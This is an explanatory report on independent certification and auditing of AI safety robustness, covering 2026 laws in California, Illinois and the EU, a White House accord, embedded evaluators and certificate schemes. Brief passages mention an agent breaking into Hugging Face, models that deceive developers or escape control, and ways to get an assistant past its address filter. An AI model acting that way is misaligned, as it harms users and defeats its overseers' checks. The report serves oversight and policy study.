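# Third-party certification of the safety robustness of deployed AI systems

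## What it means to certify that an AI system is robust

In third-party certification, an independent body checks whether a product, service or organisation meets a standard and, if it does, formally states so. Makers of aircraft, food and medical devices have long been subject to it. For AI safety, an outside body would test a system already in public use and certify that its safeguards hold when people misuse or attack it and when ordinary faults occur. Anyone who buys, insures, regulates or uses the system could then rely on the certificate without repeating the tests.

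The CDEI, a British government body for data and AI ethics, interviewed experts in fields from nuclear safety to bioethics for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It found that certification had consistently been among the last governance tools to mature, because a certifier needs a standard to certify against. Many AI standards were still in draft at the time.

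### Robustness, accuracy and capability

Safety robustness is the degree to which a system's safeguards keep working under deliberate attack, unusual input and changed conditions. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful behaviour, such as training a model to refuse, filtering, monitoring or limiting who gets access.

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The shop buys access to a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the order database and adds a filter that blocks any reply containing another customer's address. The assistant's accuracy is the share of ordinary questions ("where is my parcel?") that it answers correctly. Its capability is the range of things it can do, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or reading Polish. Its safety robustness is how reliably the filter and any other safeguards keep addresses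 hidden despite attacks, accidents and changes to the system. A stranger may ask for an address one letter at a time, or pose as a courier. A customer may paste in a long, garbled email that accidentally confuses the filter. The shop may switch to a newer model that phrases addresses in a way the filter does not catch.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. The assistant may answer 98 of 100 ordinary customer questions correctly and still give an address to anyone who asks for it spelled backwards, which none of the 100 customers did. Greater capability can also make a system less robust. If a model can write in simple ciphers, an attacker can use that ability to get past a filter that recognises only plain text. An assistant can also be perfectly robust but useless if it refuses every request.

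The word "robust" is incomplete without further details, just as "water-resistant" is on a watch without a depth. A claim that the assistant is robust has to specify which harm the safeguards prevent, how much skill and time the attacker has, which changes in conditions count, and how often a failure is tolerable. AI auditing has no agreed way to specify these details, so a certifier has to find them in a standard or make them up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the companies with the most capable models, has a long glossary that defines safeguard, safety and security but not robustness.

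### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. It need not produce a pass or fail result. An audit is more demanding, because a qualified party must work systematically through evidence to give assurance that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for testing and certification, adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit begins. If the shop hires a team of hackers to see what breaks, the team is doing an evaluation. If the shop first writes down that no address may leak to an attacker who has a day to try, the same team can audit the filter against that requirement.

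Researchers use terms such as "audit" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, requires an audit to have independent auditors, follow a standard or certification systematically, and evaluate the whole system for system-level risks. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers refer to an established standard or certification, and over 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. The field is young, which may explain much of this, but an AI system described as "audited" may not have been assessed against any criteria it could have failed.

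The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, defines certification as a formal statement by an independent body that an organisation, its personnel, systems or products meet objective standards, typically made by issuing a mark or label. Accreditation is a formal statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Neither is a warranty, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

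It also matters who does the checking, and ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's stake in the result. A first-party check is the provider's own, and the provider's formal statement of the outcome is called a declaration. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as the shop when it tries out a model before buying. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who tests the filter under the developer's control therefore still counts as first-party, and a regulator enforcing consumer-protection law counts as second-party because it represents users. The definition of a third party does not mention payment, so a certifier that depends on developers' fees for its income qualifies as long as developers do not control it. ISO/IEC distinguish independence (freedom from control) from impartiality (freedom from bias), and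 a body could well have one without the other.

### The parts of a certificate

Suppose the shop displays a badge with the words "certified robust". The badge is based on a certificate in which an independent body attests that version 4.2 of the language model refused at least 95% of the 400 harmful requests on the certifier's own list when the certifier ran them on 3 March. The certificate lasts a year, and the certifier may withdraw it after an annual review.

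Even if all of this is true, the customer still has almost no idea whether a stranger can get her address out of the assistant. If she trusts the assistant anyway, her trust is misplaced in the sense used in CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), which distinguishes being trusted from deserving trust. Brundage and colleagues borrow a term from financial auditing for a closely related problem, the "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check.

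The certificate covers only the model, not the shop's filter, instructions or database. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that nearly all current assurance is limited in this way, although what happens to people depends on access controls, the safeguards around the model and who uses it for what. They advocate certification, which gives their criticism some weight. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a check on one component as if it settled the risk of the whole system. Here the error could overstate or understate the risk, because the shop's filter may block a model's unsafe outputs, and its database link may leak data even if the model is safe.

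A certificate can also cover only how an organisation manages its AI work, and not the product itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for AI management systems, so a company can meet it without the certifier ever testing its product against attacks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, and wants joint certificates that would deliver the benefits of both.

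Certifying a larger object is difficult, and there is also a commercial temptation to keep the object small. CDEI take from accounting five elements of any assurance engagement: a relationship among three parties (the one responsible, the practitioner who checks and the user of the result), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. A proper subject matter is identifiable and can be evaluated consistently. A frozen copy of a model meets this description much better than the shop's assistant, which has changing instructions, changing data and thousands of inventive customers. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want auditors to look at the whole company, arguing that even a model that never reaches the public can do harm. A reader would learn more from a certificate that covered a wider object, but the certifier would find it harder to vouch for.

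The claim in the shop's certificate is about the past. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that something is true and can cover results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that something is plausible for an intended future use. The customer wants to know how the system will behave next month, but the certifier has verified how it behaved on 3 March. Even for that day, the 95% figure allows for 20 successful requests out of 400, and a thief needs only one to succeed. The list of requests may also cover weapons but not addresses.

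The standard is the certifier's own list. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows this, because a certifier can own a certification scheme and a requirement is any stated need or expectation, detailed or general, so even an undemanding list counts as a standard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute found that early drafts of AI governance standards either deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" development open or defined it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments and societies want. It concludes that governments should set the aims. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raises a related concern that certifying the methods of assurance firms might suggest a consensus on best practice where there is none. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a system can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the European Union's rules for high-risk AI and the main American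 risk-management framework without bringing measurable benefit to anyone. A robustness certificate need not show benefit, but any standard about procedure can likewise be met without achieving its purpose. For example, if the requirement is that a company regularly test its filters, a company with a bad filter passes as long as it runs the tests.

Two certificates with identical wording can rest on very different evidence. One certifier may have read the developer's paperwork, while another may have spent a month attacking the system with full access to its internals. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how strong the evidence is. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. The lowest level corresponds to the best of current practice, and the top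 two are not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models, shops adjust the software around them and users change their habits. If the shop moves to version 4.3 in April, its badge will refer to a version it no longer uses. Leaving out the version number would be worse, since the certificate would then seem to cover models that nobody has tested. ISO/IEC provide for surveillance, meaning repeated checks that keep a statement valid. Brundage and colleagues want a quicker process, in which a certificate lapses or goes to review automatically once a material change undermines its assumptions.

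Finally, the body that issued the certificate decides whether to withdraw it or suspend it for a time. The shop's certifier has committed to waiting for the annual review, so the badge can stay up for most of a year after a leak. Withdrawing a certificate protects people only if everyone who accepted it learns of the withdrawal and stops accepting it.

### The chain of delegation

The customer relies on the certifier because she cannot test the filter. Since she cannot judge the certifier either, she also relies on the designating authority, which decides who may act as a certifier and can withdraw that right. The customer is a relying party, as is any insurer, regulator or court that acts on the certificate.

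| Link | Task | What it must trust the others for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirement | Certifiers apply it as intended; developers and users report the harms it fails to prevent |
| Designating authority | Approves and removes certifiers | The standard is worth meeting; certifiers are candid about their skills and conflicts of interest |
| Certifier | Tests and issues the certificate | The developer hands over the system it really runs and reports changes; the authority keeps careless rivals out |
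| Developer | Builds the system and submits it | The certifier keeps secrets and is as strict with competitors |
| Relying party | Acts on the certificate | All of the above |

Britain already has a chain of this kind. ISO and IEC publish the management-system standard. The national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses the certifiers, and the certifiers assess companies. In 2025, UKAS had applications from 12 organisations in progress in a second round of its programme. But the certificates that companies receive cover their management systems. The UK government expressly left the certification of AI products out of its roadmap, so nobody in the chain vouches for the shop's filter.

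The weakest point of certification is probably the certifier's dependence on the developer for information. The UK government reports that assurance firms struggle to get the information they need because their clients worry about commercial secrets or have never organised their records. Even a certifier with access has to confirm that the company has left out nothing material, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Until the highest assurance levels become feasible, every certificate will depend partly on the developer's honesty.

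"The developer" is often several companies. In the example, one firm trained the model and the shop built the filter, so each can blame the other when an address leaks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that AI has no well-developed reference architecture, meaning an agreed map of responsibilities that a certifier could use to work out whom to ask about a given claim. Brundage and colleagues would start with the model's maker, since a check on the shop is fully credible only if someone has also checked the model it uses. They accept that someone else would still have to assess the shop's own deployment.

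### Four questions

Whether independent bodies can certify robustness depends first on whether they can measure it. A certifier has limited time and one version of the system, and must use its test results to draw conclusions about attacks that nobody has yet tried. If the tests cannot support those conclusions, the certificates will provide little evidence of robustness, however well the certification process is run.

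Even if the tests are good enough, the certifier must also be reliable, which means being willing to fail a developer that pays its fees and could hire another certifier.

Owners of films and music have long required the makers of players to build devices whose copy protection is hard to break. They have a reason to enforce those terms because copying costs them money. When an AI safeguard fails, however, the loss may fall on a stranger who has no contract with anyone involved. It is unclear who would then have both the motive and the power to insist on a strict certificate.

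If several designating authorities approve certifiers and accept one another's certificates, a developer can look for the most lenient route to certification. The stricter authorities would then need a way to refuse a bad certificate, or get it revoked, without ending mutual acceptance altogether.

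## Laws and schemes for independent AI assessment in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, California and Illinois enacted laws on independent AI assessment, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and the leading American developers promised to give outside auditors access. Voluntary certificates were already on sale. These schemes check very different things, and a system can do well under one of them even if no one has tried to break its safeguards.

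### California: designated and registered auditors

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the people who assess AI but set no requirements for AI systems.

SB 813 creates a category of AI auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO), which the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure those risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set rules for how auditors apply, which ones qualify and how it will suspend or remove them. The removal procedures must consider, among other things, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, missing records and cybersecurity lapses.

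Applicants must state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require the agency to set a minimum level of resistance to attack. Two IVOs could therefore test the same online shop's assistant in different ways, reach opposite conclusions and both keep their designation.

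An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It must also be free of that company's control.

Hiring an IVO is voluntary. If the shop hires one and learns that its assistant leaks addresses, SB 813 does not require the shop to fix the leak or tell anyone. The IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but it need not include its findings about particular systems. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, no report will arrive before 2029.

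If a customer sues over a leak, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The shop can present the audit as evidence that it took care, and the customer can reply that the auditor never tested for leaks. The agency must also post a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early drafts went much further. They would have let private bodies certify the safety of models and applications and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A later draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have had a new state commission publish "advanced safety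 standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. Legislators removed all of this before the final vote and enacted a scheme for approving assessors instead.

The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a company hires hackers to test a filter that no state law requires, they probably do not need to register.

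Registration is weak evidence of competence, because auditors do not have to pass an examination. An auditor supplies its name, the laws under which it works, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that names its standards. It must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

AB 1405's rules on conduct are more substantive. The auditor must assign people with the necessary skills, follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist and keep its evidence for ten years. Its report must list whatever it could not assess, including any gaps in its access. This list would help readers spot a certificate based only on paperwork, but the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

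AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own work or auditing a company in which they have an interest that would compromise their independence. A person who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may not work on the audit. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the audit is under way, whereas earlier drafts barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants meet the independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency can remove other auditors from the register for violations, after giving them notice and a chance to correct the violations, and can refer them to the attorney general.

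### Illinois: compulsory annual audits

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to impose safety reporting on large AI developers and the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

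The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with one section of the Act. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

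That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outsiders to assess whether those measures work, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

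The developer decides how demanding its framework is. Suppose two developers each hire a team to try to get help with a biological weapon from its new model, and both teams succeed on the first day. The first developer's framework requires only that managers consider the team's findings before release, so they consider them and release the model. The second developer's framework forbids release until such a team has failed, but its managers release the model anyway. An auditor could find that only the first developer complied, although the two models are equally easy to break.

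The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so a good auditor might well describe the first team's success. But the Act doesn't set a level of resistance that the model had to reach. The audit also covers only catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A leak of a few customers' addresses is far outside this definition.

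Illinois does not license or register the auditors. They must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

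The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to test it would have to argue that it counts as one of those materials. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Many of these conditions would be familiar to accountants, but they would make it awkward to repeat a test.

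Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who will therefore often have to judge compliance from a document the developer has edited.

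A developer faces a penalty if it fails to have the audit done, fails to publish the required documents, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework, but a bad audit report alone carries no penalty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty section does not let the state take a model off the market. A developer may also satisfy the Act by complying with a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, if that law requires comparable audits.

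### The European Union: self-assessment, with exceptions

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against errors and faults, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, for example by tampering with the training data or crafting inputs that make a model fail. But the Act lets most providers judge for themselves whether they have met these requirements.

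A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In all of these except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on it. For instance, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants can declare it robust without an outside test.

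A notified body must assess a biometric system, such as one that picks faces out of a stadium crowd, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. A provider that has done so can assess the system itself. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a member state has designated to carry out assessments, and harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority does the notified body's work.

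An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that has its own EU safety law. The provider then follows the procedure in that law, which often also involves a notified body.

A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It then issues a certificate valid for up to four years, must approve later changes that could affect compliance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The provider pays for the assessment. Selling a system without the required assessment is unlawful, and fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

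These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed areas. The EU amended the Act in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moving the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that the harmonised standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs. One of the first draft standards, on quality management, had gone out for public comment only the month before.

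The missing standards affect biometrics in particular. Without them or a substitute from the Commission, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would have to use a notified body, and those bodies would have to decide what "robust" means without an agreed European definition.

Most chatbots, including the shop's assistant, are not high-risk and do not need this kind of assessment. The Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial tests, but no notified body has to confirm the results.

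### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to put internal controls on its models, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by models to access systems without authorization. An internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls and the internal team's monitoring operate as intended, and a board committee ensures that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. The accord does not name auditors, set technical standards for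 their tests, impose penalties or create a government certificate.

Each company picks its own external auditor. As in Illinois, the auditor measures the controls against the company's own intentions. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, monitoring that catches half is operating as intended.

Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that nothing the government had released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its members did put some pressure on the companies on 3 December, when they met the signatories and agreed dates with them, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists from a White House statement. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum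 standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date.

The order of these dates is odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor can use the month to prepare and could press for stricter standards, but its client would not have to accept them.

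### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, had started work under these terms in October and would publish its risk assessments. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, generally, the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture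 could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

METR's freedom to publish is probably its strongest protection. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. The Illinois law also requires developers to justify their redactions, but it does not expressly give auditors the right to dispute them publicly.

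Clubic reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has publicity as its main sanction.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

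OpenAI took a smaller step on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may grant more access later.

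Embedded evaluators can learn things that outside testers cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version, shortly before release, come too late to catch dangers that arise during development or internal use, and that they miss the company's safety procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the incident it cites, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, did happen during development.

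Evaluators therefore mostly study something other than the shop's assistant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, deals with models that covertly work against their developers. It proposes that the developer make a safety claim, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify before reporting publicly. This could produce strong evidence about robustness if the claim were specific, for example that an attacker with a week to spare could not get past a certain filter. A vaguer claim would be easier to verify but less useful to anyone relying on the result. Even with a specific claim, the outcome would be a report rather than a certificate that can expire or be revoked.

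### Certificates already on sale

For companies that want a certificate to show customers now, the most established option is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that a company can meet without any test of its product. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers, including how much their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit.

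Under the new ISO/IEC 42006 standard, a certifier cannot pass off an afternoon's visit by someone with no knowledge of AI as a proper audit. This makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more reliable evidence of good management, but the certificate still covers only how a company manages AI. The company pays for certification, which normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A company that fails to correct serious problems can lose its certificate but does not have to withdraw its product.

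AIUC-1 comes much closer to meeting the shop's needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance, first published it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Companies apply voluntarily and pay for the assessment. Approved outside auditors review their policies and controls, and independent testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by using hidden instructions to get it to ignore its rules. The certificate lasts a year, but the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

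If the shop submitted its assistant, the testers could attack the model, the shop's instructions, the database connection and the filter together, as a thief would. Quarterly tests would also catch a change of model sooner than the annual review in the previous section's example. However, the start-up that writes the standard has a commercial interest in certifying many companies. It also sells insurance, so it has reason to keep out agents that will cause expensive claims.

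### Which scheme certifies robustness?

| Scheme | What the assessor checks | Who may assess | Who pays | Compulsory? | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Risks of an AI system, by methods the IVO proposes | Auditors that the state designates | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | No | No penalty; a court may consider the audit |
| AB 1405 (California) | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee | Registration is; AB 1405 itself orders no audits | No penalty for the company under AB 1405; auditors who break its rules can lose their registration |
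| SB 315 (Illinois) | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Any competent third party with no financial interest | The developer | Yes, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the Act |
| EU AI Act | Requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometrics and products | The provider | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No lawful sale; large fines |
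| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work as it intends | An external auditor that the company picks | The company | No | The board committee sees to repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | How a developer manages risk, seen from inside | Organisations that the developer invites | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may fund themselves | No | Bad publicity |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of its AI work | Certifiers, with 42006 as their standard | The company | No | No certificate |
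| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it, including under attack | Approved auditors and testers | The company | No | No certificate |

AIUC-1 is the only scheme covered here that already issues certificates based on repeated attacks on a deployed system. The certificate shows that an agent has met one private company's requirements, but a buyer would still need the test results to know how hard the agent is to break.

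From December 2027, notified bodies in the EU will be able to certify that a biometric system meets a legal robustness requirement, enforceable through fines and a sales ban. This will apply to a small class of systems, and the European standards meant to define the requirement were still unfinished when the EU postponed it.

None of the other schemes certifies the robustness of a deployed system. An IVO in California could assess it, but SB 813 neither requires a certificate nor defines what one would mean. The Illinois audit and the White House accord measure developers largely against the developers' own plans, and embedded evaluators publish findings about risk inside a company. For now, a customer of the shop can get independent assurance about the whole assistant only if the shop has paid for certification under AIUC-1 or something like it.

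## The case for accredited private certifiers

AIUC-1 is one company's standard, so a buyer who relies on it has to trust that company's judgement. Supporters of accredited private certifiers want private experts to test the systems, and a public authority to decide which experts are competent and withdraw accreditation from those who test badly.

### Why private experts under public supervision

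The argument starts from the developers' conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own model also wants to release it before competitors release theirs, so its managers have a reason to press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification.

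If developers published everything, outsiders could check their safety claims, but attackers could use the same information. A thief who could read the rules of an online shop's filter could write a request that gets past it. Publishing everything would also reveal trade secrets, and much of the evidence takes expertise to interpret. An auditor who has promised confidentiality can study the evidence and publish only the conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books.

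Although a government agency could do the same work, Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to keep up with new models. They add that because governments already write and enforce the rules, leaving most audits to others would prevent one institution from controlling all oversight. But they expect purely private auditing to decay into "compliance theater" unless governments set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. They therefore want a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen".

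Advocates of private certifiers have stronger evidence for outside testing than for private testing. The clearest success they cite is the work of two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Some governments can evidently hire skilled testers. The case for private certifiers therefore depends on whether a few public teams could repeatedly examine every leading developer as its systems change.

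Some supporters would make outside tests compulsory. Anthropic argued in 2024 that industry, government and academia should work out a testing regime through trial and error. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wrote in an essay that the release of models that fall short "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The California Assembly's privacy committee quoted the essay in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813.

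A legal duty to hire an auditor is of little use if no competent auditors exist. Several earlier California AI bills had included audit requirements, but none had become law. Business groups opposing AB 1405, the bill that set up the auditors' register, called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and complained that it had no common procedures or rules of conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. Supporters of accreditation can cite the business groups' complaint as a reason to accredit auditors first and require audits later.

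### Auditing the frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing for companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would see confidential information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. They could therefore criticise a weak safety framework, whereas the compulsory audit in Illinois mainly establishes whether the developer followed the framework it wrote.

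The corresponding author, Miles Brundage, and four of his co-authors work for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Others work for organisations that could sell such audits or already sell something similar. Two are from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes AIUC-1, and one is from UL Solutions, a commercial testing and certification company. Three are from METR and two are from Apollo Research, which both already assess developers' models. These organisations would gain work if every frontier developer needed an audit.

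The paper notes that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement. Some of its recommendations would restrict auditors, notably a supervisor that could revoke their accreditation. The authors' interests are a reason to be cautious about their estimates of cost and readiness, but less of a reason to doubt their account of what auditors would miss, since that account does little to promote auditing.

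The plan has eight design principles, which concern the risks covered, the object of the audit, the level of assurance, access, monitoring, the auditors, their methods and the report.

The risks fall into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every entry that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list includes the harms people have already noticed, but not that it includes harms nobody has reported.

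The audit covers the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. At a minimum, the auditor needs to be able to send a system large numbers of requests. For stronger conclusions, the auditor also needs access to the model's internal workings, incident reports, records of computing use, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Developers should supply versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, because these show how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

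Developers will reasonably fear leaks. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and a team can divide the most sensitive material among its members. The auditor's test questions also need protection, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass them. The developer must therefore agree not to view, keep or train on them without permission. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

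Under the monitoring principle, the faster something changes, the more often auditors check it. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each new release, and use software to watch for changes in filters and settings. Auditors must be experts with no direct financial stake in the outcome, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. Auditors should set their criteria in advance and document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it. They should still be free to choose their tests and follow up unexpected findings. The published summary should include the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, and the auditor should attest that it is fair.

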